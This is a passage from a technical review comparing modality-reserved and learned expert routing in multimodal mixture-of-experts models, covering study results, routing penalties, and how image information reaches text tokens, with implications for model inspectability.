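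The number of experts doesn't explain it either, since 16 lies between Apple's eight and Qwen3-VL's 128. Model size doesn't explain it, because Apple's model falls within the range the data-mixture study covers. The shared expert is also a doubtful explanation. It could in principle reduce the need for specialisation by handling what images and text have in common, but Aria developed visual experts despite having two shared experts in each layer.

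The different metrics can't explain it, because a layer with a divergence of 0.003 couldn't contain several experts that take only images or only text.

Image tokenisation is a more plausible explanation, because only the data-mixture models turn images into discrete codes. They look up each code's vector in a learned table, as they do for text tokens, so image and text tokens may be more alike when they reach the first router.

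However, the router would need only a consistent difference between the two groups of vectors, and training could easily create one by giving all image codes a component that words lack. Liang and colleagues found that the vectors in an ordinary transformer clustered by modality even when images and speech entered as discrete tokens. If the same holds for the data-mixture models, the vectors contained enough information to separate images from text, but the routers didn't use it. Researchers could test both remaining explanations on the smallest model, which has 457 million parameters. One run would change only which tokens the software balances together, and another would replace the image codes with continuous patches.

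## What direct comparisons of the two designs found

Three research groups have trained both designs under otherwise similar conditions. Their results conflict, but most of the conflict disappears if one looks at text prediction and image prediction separately. Mustafa and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Lin and colleagues got a lower overall loss with reserved experts, while Shukor and colleagues got a lower loss with a learned router.

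### LIMoE: almost identical accuracy

The standard LIMoE model has one router for all tokens and 32 experts per layer. Mustafa and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. The first has separate routers for image and text tokens, but each router can send a token to any of the 32 experts, so modality influences the choice of expert without restricting it. The second also has separate routers, but it reserves five experts for text and 27 for images.

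| Design | Zero-shot ImageNet | ImageNet, ten labelled images per category | Finding the image for a caption | Finding the caption for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One router, shared experts | 56.9% | 50.5% | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| Two routers, shared experts | 56.8% | 50.5% | 25.6% | 40.1% |
| Two routers, reserved experts | 56.8% | 50.1% | 25.1% | 39.1% |

The first row averages three runs of the standard model, and the other rows are single runs. The standard model's three runs ranged from 38.5 to 40.4 per cent at finding captions, so the slightly lower score of the reserved experts could be chance. With ten labelled images per category, the standard model's runs ranged only from 50.4 to 50.6 per cent. The reserved experts scored just below that range, but one run is too few to tell whether the gap is real. The gap is small compared with the standard model's lead over an ordinary transformer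 without experts, which scored 43.8 per cent on the same test.

The designs differed more in how easy they were to train. Mustafa and colleagues found that training was more stable with reserved experts and needed no entropy losses. This may be because text has spare capacity that image tokens can't use. Text makes up 7.5 per cent of the tokens, so an equal load would give it 2.4 of the 32 experts, but the researchers gave it five. Each text expert therefore handles about 3.2 tokens per image-caption pair on average, against 7.3 for each image expert.

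The version with two routers and shared experts may also have been easier to train. Its soft minimum was four text experts. With the same minimum, the standard model's results ranged from 21.9 to 55.7 per cent across seven runs with different image thresholds, while the version with two routers got 56.8 per cent in one run. That single result could be luck, but routing that takes account of each token's modality may bring some of the stability of hard assignment without reserving any experts.

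Mustafa and colleagues also trained two ordinary transformers, one for images and one for text, which separates the attention weights as well. This pair got 54.7 per cent in the zero-shot test, less than any of the three LIMoE versions. It did slightly better at retrieval, with 26.6 and 41.3 per cent, though the difference was within the margin of error. Neither transformer has experts, so the pair differs from LIMoE in capacity as well as in degree of separation, and we can't tell which difference mattered.

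### MoMa: a gain for images and a loss for text

Lin and colleagues compared two models with eight experts per layer and about 7.1 billion parameters each. In one, all eight experts can process both images and text. The other, MoMa, has four experts for images and four for text. Both use expert-choice routing. The comparison also included an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model. All three models trained on one trillion tokens and use the same amount of computation per token.

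Overall, MoMa matched the ordinary model's training loss with 3.7 times less computation, and the mixed experts matched it with 3 times less. On images, the savings were 5.2-fold for MoMa and 2.8-fold for the mixed experts, but on text they were 2.6-fold and 3-fold. MoMa therefore needs 46 per cent less computation than the mixed experts to reach the same loss on images and 15 per cent more on text.

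Training loss is an imperfect measure here because expert choice lets later tokens influence the routing. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested the models on held-out data, using the auxiliary routers. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

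| What the model predicts | No experts | One text, one image expert | Eight mixed experts | Four text, four image experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, given the image | 21.7 | 21.9 | **18.9** | 20.9 |
| Flickr30k captions, given the image | 28.6 | 29.3 | **24.2** | 26.6 |
| Answers to questions about images (VQAv2) | 20.0 | 19.8 | **18.9** | 19.8 |
| Text in web documents (Obelics) | 14.3 | 13.8 | **12.5** | 13.0 |
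| Text in Shutterstock data | 48.7 | **7.6** | 33.7 | 10.5 |
| COCO images, given the caption | 458.3 | 416.7 | 426.5 | **392.5** |
| Flickr30k images, given the caption | 559.4 | 508.6 | 518.5 | **479.6** |
| Images in web documents (Obelics) | 64.7 | 59.3 | 59.2 | **55.8** |
| Images in Shutterstock data | 245.8 | 221.5 | 226.6 | **205.7** |

The held-out results follow the same pattern as the training losses. MoMa is best at predicting images in all four tests, and the mixed experts are best at predicting text in four of five. The exception is the Shutterstock text, where both models with reserved experts do far better than the others. Lin and colleagues don't explain this result. It is weak evidence for reserving text experts, because no other text result resembles it and, judging from the perplexities, text makes up only about 2 per cent of the tokens in that set.

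The mixed experts also did slightly better on eight text-only tests of commonsense reasoning, averaging 54.8 per cent against 54.2 for MoMa. They scored higher on five of the eight. MoMa did much better on OpenBookQA, with 47.0 per cent against 42.2, and without that test the mixed experts' average lead grows from 0.6 to 1.3 points.

The model with one expert per modality, which has two feed-forward networks per layer, predicts images about as well as the model with eight mixed experts. It is clearly worse at predicting text, except on the Shutterstock data. Image prediction seems to benefit mainly from having its own weights, while text prediction benefits from having more experts to choose from.

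This smaller model also captioned images slightly worse than the model without experts, despite having more weights. Its text-only results improved, so the text network wasn't the problem. One possible reason is that a shared feed-forward network helps the model connect images with words, which would fit VLMo's small gain from adding a mixed expert in its upper layers. However, the differences are only 1 to 2 per cent and come from single runs.

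MoMa saves arithmetic operations, but its experts are slower to run. In smaller models matched to 435 million parameters, the mixed experts reduced training speed by 9 per cent and MoMa by 17 per cent. If the same slowdowns applied at the larger size, the mixed experts would reduce training time about 2.7-fold and MoMa about 3.1-fold, shrinking MoMa's lead from 23 to 12 per cent. For the version with one expert per modality, Lin and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to finding each modality's tokens, which the software could avoid repeating by finding them once and reusing the result in every layer.

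### Apple: eight learned experts against two fixed networks

Shukor and colleagues compared a learned router over eight experts with a fixed rule that sends image tokens to one feed-forward network and text tokens to another. They trained both designs at several model sizes and with varying amounts of data. The learned router gave a lower loss on captioned images and on web documents that combine text and images. They conclude that modality-agnostic routing works better than modality-aware routing.

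The models had the same number of active parameters but can't have had the same total, because a layer with eight experts contains four times as many feed-forward weights as a layer with two networks. Shukor and colleagues list only active parameters for their mixture-of-experts models and give no count for the models with fixed networks, so the totals have to be estimated. Their model with 932 million active parameters has 24 layers of width 1,632. With the usual proportions, about 510 million of its active parameters are in feed-forward networks. The total would then be about 4.5 billion with eight experts and about 1.4 billion with two networks.

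The result shows that a large pool of learned experts works better than one fixed network per modality for the same computation per token, which is useful to an engineer with memory to spare. It doesn't show that a learned router beats a fixed rule, because the advantage could come entirely from the extra weights. A version with four text experts and four image experts would have tested the rule itself.

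Shukor and colleagues tried only one configuration of experts and acknowledge that the findings may vary with others. They also argue that the learned router may be preferable because it produces both specialised and shared experts. This could plausibly explain the lower loss, but their experiment can't separate the benefit of sharing from that of size.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Learned routing | Hard assignment | Total weights | What the model learns to do | Lower loss or higher accuracy |
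|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 32 experts | 5 text, 27 image | Equal | Match images with captions | No clear difference |
| Lin and colleagues | 8 experts | 4 text, 4 image | Equal | Predict words and image codes | Hard assignment on images, learned routing on most text |
| Shukor and colleagues | 8 experts | 1 text, 1 image | Unequal | Predict words | Learned routing |

Apple's models take in images as continuous patches but generate only text, so they have no image-prediction loss, and only Lin and colleagues' text results can be fairly compared with theirs. Those results agree with Apple's. Lin and colleagues tested the same pair of designs, eight open experts against one network per modality. The open experts predicted text better in four of the five held-out tests and had the higher average score in commonsense reasoning.

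They also tested a version with four experts per modality, which Apple's study lacked, so we can roughly estimate how much of the advantage comes from the number of experts. On web text, the perplexity gap between mixed and reserved experts fell from 1.3 to 0.5 when each modality had four experts instead of one. On COCO captions, it fell from 3.0 to 2.0. The gap on commonsense reasoning fell from 1.5 points to 0.6, and the gap on questions about images didn't change. If Apple's models behave similarly, a substantial part of the learned router's advantage comes from its larger pool of experts, but probably not all of it.

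The remaining gap also has two possible explanations. Text tokens may benefit from sharing experts with images, or they may have too few experts in MoMa, where a text token can go to four experts rather than the eight available in the mixed model. Giving each modality eight experts would remove that difference but double the model's expert weights. No comparison can equalise both the total number of experts and the number available to each token.

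MoMa's advantage on images could not have appeared in Apple's experiment, because Apple's model predicts only text, and better image processing helps only if it improves those predictions. MoMa also predicts image codes, so its experts can reduce the loss on those codes directly.

The routing method may also have made the mixed experts look worse on images in Lin and colleagues' study. Their mixed experts choose tokens from the whole batch, so images and text compete for places. If half of the tokens are text but text fills 60 per cent of the places, text tokens get an average of 1.2 expert passes each and image tokens only 0.8, while in MoMa both get exactly 1. Lin and colleagues don't report how the places were divided. Images still gained almost as much from the mixed experts as text did, 2.8-fold against 3-fold, so they probably weren't badly short of computation. Apple's models can't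 have this imbalance, because every token chooses exactly one expert and none is dropped.

LIMoE's tie fits this account fairly well. Its text is 16-token captions, which need far less capacity than the general text in MoMa's training data. The learned router had a soft minimum of nine text experts, and replacing them with five reserved ones made little difference. LIMoE is also trained only to match images with captions and never predicts an image, so its results could not show the gain that reserved image experts produced in MoMa.

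### Baidu's change from hard assignment to learned routing

The Chinese technology company Baidu has used both designs in successive models. TechNode's *Baidu open-sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025) describes ten models with up to 424 billion parameters. The multimodal ones share some parameters between modalities and reserve others for one modality. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B A3B*, the documentation for one of them, calls this "modality-isolated routing" and says it lets the model train on text and images together without one hindering the learning of the other. Baidu also added a loss on the router and another to balance tokens between modalities.

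Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that reads and generates text, images, video and audio. It uses learned routing and activates less than 3 per cent of its parameters per token.

Baidu still regards interference as a danger, warning in the report that naive sharing between modalities is "prone to unstable optimization and performance degradation". To prevent this, it now trains all modalities from scratch with a common prediction objective and uses a very large pool of experts, whose loads it balances without an extra loss. It expects learned routing to help knowledge transfer between modalities and to improve performance on each one as experts specialise.

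Another reason given for learning the assignment is that engineers don't have to decide how many experts each modality should get, a decision that becomes difficult with more than two modalities. In 2022, Mustafa and colleagues raised the same objection to reserving experts for each modality. If engineers working on ERNIE 5.0 separated text, images, video and audio, and also separated reading from generation for everything except text, they would need seven expert groups and would have to choose a size for each.

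Baidu changed the modalities, the training objective and the model size along with the design, so the change is not a controlled comparison of the two designs. Baidu states that ablations support the new routing. It also reports that the experts specialise clearly, mainly by task and less by modality.

In ERNIE 5.0, the effects of task and token format on routing are hard to separate. The model uses continuous features from two vision networks to understand images and discrete codes to generate them. A router could therefore distinguish the two tasks by token format, without having learned anything about understanding or generation. BAGEL's fixed rule similarly divides the tokens of its two image encoders.

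Baidu's finding would mean that "image expert" is often the wrong category to look for when inspecting a model. The experts that help the model interpret images may be largely different from those that help it generate them, and some of these experts may also process text. Reserving experts by modality would impose a simple division that doesn't match the one such a model tends to learn.

### No comparison of inspectability

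The three controlled studies compared loss, accuracy, training stability and speed, but none tested which design is easier to inspect. Mustafa and colleagues examined what individual experts process and, in their largest model, found experts for hands and eyes, textures, animals, food and doors. But they did this only for models with a joint router, so it is unknown whether the 27 reserved image experts would have been easier or harder to describe.

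Shukor and colleagues likewise calculated specialisation scores only for the learned router. The score under their fixed rule would have been one by construction. Lin and colleagues report no analysis of what the experts in either design had learned. Their two models would suit such an analysis well because they have the same data, computation and number of experts. An investigator could describe each of MoMa's four image experts and the other model's eight mixed experts, then test how well each description predicts which new inputs the expert receives. Zheng and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, still list interpretable routing as an open challenge.

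In LIMoE, assigning experts to modalities in advance barely reduced accuracy and made training easier. In MoMa, it required 15 per cent more computation for text and slowed training somewhat, but brought a large gain on images. These results suggest that an engineer can guarantee which weights process each modality with only moderate losses in accuracy or efficiency, at least with two modalities and tokens that are easy to label.

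## Designs between the two: shared experts and soft guidance

The controlled comparisons mostly compare fully open experts with fully reserved ones, but there are designs in between. Some keep the reserved experts and add shared experts that both modalities can use, so a rule still guarantees part of the separation. Others leave every expert open and add a training penalty that encourages images and text to use different experts, which makes separation more likely but doesn't guarantee any of it.

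### Reserved experts plus shared ones

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MoIIE*, divide each layer's experts into three groups: one for images, one for text and one for both. Their standard model has one image expert, one text expert and two shared experts. Each modality $m$ has its own router matrix $W_g^m$, which scores only the experts reserved for $m$ and the shared ones:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{top-}K(x W_g^{m})\big)$$

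In the standard model, $K = 2$, so each token uses two of the three experts open to it, and at least one of the two must be shared. Wang and colleagues write that some tokens may activate only reserved experts, which is impossible in this model but possible in a larger version with two image, two text and four shared experts.

Lou, Yang and You (2026), in *MoST*, use a different rule for speech and text. They start from a pretrained language model and split its experts by index number, half for text and half for audio. The router computes softmax probabilities $p_i$ over all the experts, and a mask $M_{m,i}$ then sets those of the other modality's experts to zero. A separate shared expert processes every token:

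$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} M_{m,i}\, p_i(x)\, E_i(x) + E_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

MoST applies the softmax before the mask, so closed experts still affect the weights of the open ones. In the earlier four-expert example, the word "dog" had a probability of 0.33 for expert 3, its best text expert, when all experts were open. MoST would send "dog" to expert 3 with a weight of 0.33, whereas a softmax over the text experts alone would give 0.73. MoST doesn't redistribute the closed experts' probability to the open ones, so the shared expert contributes relatively more.

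Wang and colleagues compared MoIIE with three alternatives, training them on the same data. All the mixture-of-experts models have four experts per layer, and the scores are averages over 13 multimodal tests:

| Design | Phi-3-mini, 2M examples | Phi-3-mini, 2.7M examples | LLaMA3-8B, 2M examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 57.1 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| All experts open | 57.2 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| All experts reserved | 57.4 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
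| Reserved and shared (MoIIE) | **57.9** | **60.0** | **60.6** |

MoIIE leads by a small but consistent margin of 0.5 to 0.9 points across two language models and two amounts of data. None of the 13 tests measures language ability without images, which is an important gap.

Lou and colleagues also found that their full design did better than two other versions, one with all experts open and one without the shared expert. The version without the shared expert kept the same number of routed experts, so it apparently had fewer weights and did less computation per token, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

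### SMAR: a penalty with a tolerance band

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SMAR*, leave every expert open and measure how differently images and text use them. For modality $m$ and expert $e$, let $F_{m,e}$ be the share of the modality's assignments that go to the expert. Let $R_{m,e}$ be the average weight that its tokens give the expert, counting zero for tokens that don't use it. The modality routing distribution is their product, rescaled to sum to one:

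$$q_m(e) = \frac{F_{m,e}\,R_{m,e}}{\sum_j F_{m,j}\,R_{m,j}}$$

The distance between the image distribution $q_v$ and the text distribution $q_t$ is a symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ordinary version depends on which distribution comes first, so Xia and colleagues average both directions, which gives

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e \big(q_v(e) - q_t(e)\big)\ln\frac{q_v(e)}{q_t(e)}$$

Training adds a penalty only when $d$ leaves a tolerance band:

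$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SMAR}} = \max(0,\; d_{\min} - d) + \max(0,\; d - d_{\max})$$

The product $FR$ counts frequency twice, because a rarely used expert already has a low average weight. With one expert per token, the product is the square of the expert's share. The earlier router sends images to four experts in the proportions 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, and text in the proportions 10, 30, 30 and 30. Plain shares give a distance of 0.91, but SMAR's distributions give 2.76. SMAR would penalise this router for separating the modalities too much, because 2.76 is above the band of 1.5 to 2.0 that Xia and colleagues prefer.

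Even this band requires only moderate separation. If half the experts lean towards images and half towards text, with equal weights and an even spread within each half, each modality has to send about 73 to 77 per cent of its assignments to its own half. Complete separation makes the distance infinite, so the upper limit discourages it.

SMAR's router also uses the modality label. It adds a learned offset to each expert's score, with a separate offset for each pair of modality and expert. An extremely negative offset would keep tokens of that modality from reaching that expert, so hard assignment is a limiting case of this router.

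Xia and colleagues wanted to add vision to Mixtral 8×7B without damaging its language ability, using instruction data that was only 2.5 per cent pure text. Averaged over six language tests, the model kept 86.6 per cent of its original score with SMAR, 82.8 per cent with ordinary load balancing and 81.6 per cent with neither. Most of SMAR's advantage comes from MBPP, a programming test on which the model scored 28.4 with SMAR, 14.8 with load balancing and 10.4 with neither. Without that test, the three averages would be nearly equal, at 90.7, 90.3 and 90.2 per cent.

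The final version of SMAR omits the load-balancing loss because adding it lowered some language scores. With the lowest band, 0.1 to 0.5, routing collapsed from the third layer onwards and tokens tended to go to the same expert. Sending tokens to the same expert is an easy way to keep the two distributions close when nothing else spreads the load.

### SMoES: when a token's modality is a matter of degree

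SMAR treats a text token as text in every layer. SMoES, by Bo and colleagues, instead gives each token soft modality scores that change from layer to layer. A text token that has taken in a lot of information from an image through attention may count as partly image.

One way to estimate the score follows attention. Text tokens start with a text score $s$ of 1 and image tokens with 0. In each layer, let $\tilde s$ be the average score of the tokens that a token attends to, weighted by attention. If $x$ is the token's incoming vector and $a$ is what attention adds to it, the new score is

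$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lVert a\rVert\,\tilde s + \lVert x\rVert\, s}{\lVert a\rVert + \lVert x\rVert}$$

Suppose that in the first layer "dog" gives 40 per cent of its attention to patches and the rest to text. Then $\tilde s = 0.6$, and if $a$ and $x$ are equally long, the word's score falls from 1 to 0.8.

The other estimate compares a token's vector with typical image and text vectors, without using the token's history. For each layer and modality, the software keeps a running mean and variance of every vector component, which define a Gaussian distribution. A token's score depends on how probable its vector is under the image and text distributions. A text token whose vector resembles those of image patches gets a high image score, regardless of what it attended to.

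Bo and colleagues then rank the experts in each layer by the share of text in their input and divide the ranking into eight bins. Raw counts are enough, because correcting for the number of image and text tokens wouldn't change the order. The penalty is the negative of the mutual information between soft modality and bin. They calculate it from the average routing probability that each modality gives to each bin, weighting each token by its soft score. A token with a score of 0.5 counts equally towards both modalities, so the penalty hardly affects where it goes. Load balancing applies only within each bin, so a bin that takes mostly text doesn't have to take in image patches to match the load of the others.

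### What the experiments found

Bo and colleagues built vision-language models on four pretrained language models, DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE, Moonlight-MoE and Qwen3-MoE, which have 64 or 128 routed experts per layer. They trained each with several kinds of routing on 558,000 image-caption pairs and 665,000 instruction examples, then tested them on ten multimodal and six language-only benchmarks.

Their modality specialisation index uses the balanced text share $b_e$, which corrects for unequal numbers of image and text tokens:

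$$\text{MSI} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} 2\,\big|b_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

They average this over all layers. Like the specialisation score, the index runs from 0 to 1, but it rises faster at first as the split moves away from 50/50. An expert with a 75/25 split gets 0.5 on the index and only 0.19 on the specialisation score, so the two scales aren't interchangeable.

On DeepSeekMoE, the results relative to learned routing without guidance were:

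| Routing | Index | Multimodal tests | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.177 | baseline | baseline |
| Hard assignment, 32 text and 32 image experts | 1 | −3.9% | −26.2% |
| Hard assignment, 48 text and 16 image experts | 1 | −1.8% | −14.5% |
| MoIIE, 16 text, 16 image and 32 shared experts | 0.504 | −1.5% | −13.1% |
| SMAR, band 0.5–1.0 | 0.543 | +0.6% | −11.3% |
| SMAR, band 2.5–3.0 | 0.743 | −1.3% | −25.0% |
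| SMoES with fixed modality labels | 0.904 | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| SMoES, attention score | 0.487 | **+1.8%** | **+6.2%** |
| SMoES, Gaussian score | 0.440 | +1.3% | +4.2% |

The language percentages exaggerate some of the losses. They average the relative change on each test, and the baseline solved only 10.5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Under the even hard split, that score fell to 2.5 per cent, a relative drop of 76 per cent. Without GSM8K, the language loss would fall from 26 to 16 per cent for that split, and from 11 to 8 per cent for SMAR.

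SMoES raised scores across the four models by an average of 0.9 per cent on multimodal tests and 4.2 per cent on language tests. On Qwen3-MoE, the strongest of the four, language scores barely changed (+0.1 and −0.2 per cent for the two versions).

Bo and colleagues tested their own method and chose the settings for its rivals. They point out that SMAR was designed for models with at most eight experts. MoIIE was also outside its usual conditions. Wang and colleagues make all of MoIIE's experts by copying one feed-forward network, so each group starts with everything the original network learned. DeepSeekMoE's experts already differ from one another, so reserving some of them for images takes away weights that text was using. This difference in starting points may explain why MoIIE beat open experts in one study and lost to them in the other.

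In a test with OLMoE running on two connected processors, the method also made it possible to send fewer image tokens between them. Keeping experts with similar preferences on the same processor cut the share sent from 97.7 to 15.0 per cent on one benchmark while the model read its prompt. The share of text tokens sent stayed at about 99 per cent.

### Does more separation help?

A higher index doesn't reliably improve performance. On DeepSeekMoE, raising SMAR's band increased the index from 0.543 to 0.648 and then 0.743, while the language loss grew from 11.3 to 15.3 and then 25.0 per cent. With SMoES's default settings, replacing the soft scores with fixed labels raised the index from 0.487 to 0.904 but turned an overall gain of 3.5 per cent into a loss of 0.3 per cent.

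A high index does not have to lower benchmark scores either. With a stronger penalty, SMoES reached 0.982 on OLMoE, which is almost complete separation, and still scored 0.7 per cent above the baseline over all 16 benchmarks. Hard assignment on the same model scored 7.3 or 16.6 per cent below the baseline, depending on the split. The main problem with hard assignment in these experiments therefore seems to be which experts it reserves, and how many, rather than separation itself. SMoES starts from the experts' existing preferences and adjusts the grouping during training.

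This also limits what the losses imply for models such as MoMa, which assign experts to modalities before the experts have learned anything, so the division can't cut text off from existing knowledge. The large losses are relevant to engineers who convert a fully trained language model using a modest amount of new data.

The results are also noisy. On DeepSeekMoE, four penalty weights for SMoES, each ten times smaller than the last, changed overall performance by +8.6, −6.3, +1.5 and +3.5 per cent. Bo and colleagues chose the smallest because, they acknowledge, larger weights can make training unstable. With results that vary this much, a gain of 1 or 2 per cent in a single run is weak evidence that moderate separation is best.

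### No guarantee for an inspector

A soft penalty acts only during training. Afterward, the router can still send any token to any expert, so a new kind of text could go to an expert that has so far processed only images. SMAR and SMoES also use averages over many tokens, which a few unusual tokens hardly change. An index of 0.487 corresponds to an average split of roughly 74 to 26 between an expert's preferred modality and the other, so many experts still process both modalities.

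An engineer could add a guarantee afterwards by measuring each expert's preference and adding a rule that blocks the modality it rarely receives. At an index of 0.982, the rule should redirect few tokens, but at 0.487 it would redirect many, and the model might need further training.

Measuring the routing is also useful for checking that a hard assignment is enforced. On Moonlight-MoE, Bo and colleagues' hard assignment should have had an index of exactly 1, but the index was 0.991 with one split and 0.952 with the other. They attribute this to an offset that Moonlight's router adds to its scores. If a program closes an expert by setting its score to zero and then adds a positive offset, the router can still choose that expert.

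### Shared experts: common ground or unlabelled remainder?

Shared experts make sense if some computation is useful for both modalities. Without them, image and text experts may have to learn the same thing separately, as MoMa's do with printed and typed words. Wang and colleagues found that tokens in MoIIE's early layers mostly go to the experts reserved for their modality, while in later layers tokens from both modalities go to the shared experts, often the same one. This matches the dip in separation between modalities in the middle of Apple's model, but not the rise at the end.

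Wang and colleagues say that the shared experts model associations between images and text. However, only attention can combine information from the word "dog" with information from a patch of a photograph. Sharing an expert means that the same weights process both tokens, though those weights may or may not have learned something common to the two.

The word "shared" describes only which tokens an expert may receive. Bo and colleagues' index measures how strongly each expert prefers one modality. In their MoIIE version of DeepSeekMoE, half the experts are each reserved for a single modality and score exactly 1, so they contribute 0.5 to the total of 0.504. The shared half must therefore average less than 0.01, which means that these experts have practically no preference for either modality. An inspector can't distinguish them by modality and would need to find out whether they divide the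 work by topic, task or something else.

Another test by Wang and colleagues raises doubts about the labels on the reserved experts as well. They separately evaluated the shared experts from MoIIE and the image and text experts from the fully reserved model. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the shared experts scored 74.1, the image experts 73.6 and the text experts 72.9. On reading text in images, the image experts scored 64.0 and the other two groups 63.1 each. Since all the experts began as copies of the same network, they may still do largely the same thing.

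The size of the shared part is a design choice. In MoST, every token passes through the shared expert, and in the standard MoIIE at least half of all assignments go to shared experts. In one comparison with eight experts, Wang and colleagues reduced the shared experts from four to two and added one to each group reserved for one modality. This lowered the average over seven tests only slightly, from 63.9 to 63.5.

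## What stays mixed when experts are separated

Hard assignment guarantees which weights process which tokens. An engineer might hope that it also makes the model easier to understand, for these reasons:

1. Only image tokens enter image experts.
2. Image experts therefore contain the model's image processing and nothing else.
3. Reading the image experts therefore shows how the model handles images.

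The first premise is true by design, but the second is false for most models because attention carries information from images to text and sometimes from text to images. Even where the second holds, the third doesn't follow, because an expert that processes only images could perform almost any computation on them.

### How a text expert produces the word "red"

Suppose a model with reserved experts receives a photograph of a red car and then the words "The colour of the car is". It predicts the next word from the vector of "is", the last token. Because "is" counts as text, only text experts process it.

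Imagine that two numbers in this vector matter. The first, $q$, is 1 if the text calls for a colour. The second, $r$, measures how much red the token has taken in from the picture, and it starts at 0. A patch that shows the car's door has a redness of 1, which image experts in earlier layers may have helped to detect. If "is" gives this patch 30 per cent of its attention and attention copies the redness, $r$ rises to 0.3. A neuron in a text expert then computes $\max(0,\, q + r - 1)$, and its output raises the score of the word "red":

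| Picture and text | $q$ | $r$ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car, text calls for a colour | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue car, text calls for a colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red car, text calls for a size | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but any model that answers questions about pictures has to combine image and text information somewhere. In this example, a text expert combines them. Someone who studied only the image experts might learn how the model detects red, but not how it arrives at the answer "red".

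### How much of the picture reaches the words

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested where a model keeps the visual information it needs to answer a question. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B, an ordinary transformer without experts, the same question about two pictures. The second picture might be the mirror image of the first, so that the right answer changes from "left" to "right". They then ran the first picture again, but replaced the vectors of the question's words in every layer with those from the run on the second picture.

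The words are the same in both runs, so their vectors can differ only in the information they contain from the image. If the answer switches, the model relies on the visual information in those vectors. If it doesn't, the final token, which produces the answer, must get that information directly from the image tokens.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the word vectors from a run with the real picture:

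| Task | Pictures | Answers that followed the words | Accuracy with a noise picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Coloured shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Naming an object | Photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Position relative to another object | Coloured shapes | 98.0% | 100% |
| Position relative to another object | Photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position in the picture | Coloured shapes | 0% | 100% |
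| Position in the picture | Photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |

With no picture, accuracy was between 10 and 26 per cent. The text tokens therefore hold enough visual information to answer most questions, even in tasks where the model normally gets the answer from the image tokens. The main findings also held for larger Qwen3-VL models and for two other model families.

By either route, the answer emerges at a text token, which text experts would process under hard assignment. The routes differ in how much of the answer the image experts could explain. When the model named objects, the image tokens kept the relevant information through to the later layers. When it judged relative positions, the information moved to the text tokens in the middle layers, and changing the image tokens after that no longer affected the answer. If a model with reserved experts behaved the same way, its image experts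 in the later layers would not influence answers about relative position, even if they were easy to interpret.

The route also depends on the prompt. The model relied more on the words to name objects when the prompt listed the possible answers. Stopping the final token from attending to the image raised accuracy at naming objects in photographs by 1.4 points, because the model switched to the information at the words. Blocking a route therefore doesn't show whether the model normally uses it.

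Tracing the transfer is difficult because attention consists of many parallel heads, each with its own weights. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied how ten models identify the main object in a picture. The most important heads were in the middle and later layers. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect on the answer's score. The heads that attended most to the image did not always contribute most.

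So attention weights may not reliably show when the transfer happens. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports that attention between images and text in the model PaliGemma is negligible in early layers and becomes significant only in the last few. It also reports that attention accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the changes to image tokens in most layers, and the feed-forward networks account for the rest. In a similar model with experts, examining every image expert would therefore cover only about half of the changes to image tokens.

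### The marker after the picture

The closest evidence for a model with reserved experts comes from Chameleon, the model on which MoMa is based. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found that Chameleon's image and text vectors stay almost at right angles in every layer. When they grouped the vectors by similarity, every group contained only one modality. The text vectors can still hold information about the image despite this separation.

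The information passes mainly through one token, the marker that signals the end of an image. Between layers 2 and 6, 40 to 50 per cent of the attention from text to the image part of the input went to this marker. Its vector also identified the picture's subject well, since more than 40 per cent of the 30 pictures with the most similar marker vectors belonged to the same category as the original. Ordinary image tokens gradually lost this information after layer 10. Blocking attention from the text to the marker sharply reduced performance, and editing the marker's vector changed what the model wrote about the picture.

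A rule that treats only MoMa's image codes as images would send this marker to the text experts. If MoMa transfers information as Chameleon does, its text experts would then process the token that best summarises the picture. Serra and colleagues didn't test MoMa.

### When text reaches the image experts

Text can also influence image tokens, depending on the input order and the attention mask, the rule for which tokens may attend to which. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) explains that under a causal mask, image tokens can attend to text that comes before them but not after.

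| Model with reserved experts, and its input | Text content in image experts? | Image content in text experts? |
|---|---|---|
| MoMa, picture then question | No | Yes |
| MoMa, caption then picture | Yes | No |
| VLMo, picture and sentence together | Yes | Yes |
| LIMoE variant, picture and caption | No | No |

Image generation shows most clearly that image experts process information from text. To draw a red car from a caption, MoMa has to bring information from the word "red" into the vectors of its image tokens, and its image experts then help turn that information into image codes. Lin and colleagues consider this exchange an advantage because shared attention lets the model combine images and text even though its experts are separate.

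The second premise fully holds only in the LIMoE variant, because its images and captions never attend to each other. When a picture comes before the question, as in the first row, the image experts receive no text, but training still adjusts their weights partly to reduce errors in predicting the words that follow. Apple's model with one fixed network per modality predicts only text, so those are the only prediction errors that train its image network.

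### What a single expert does

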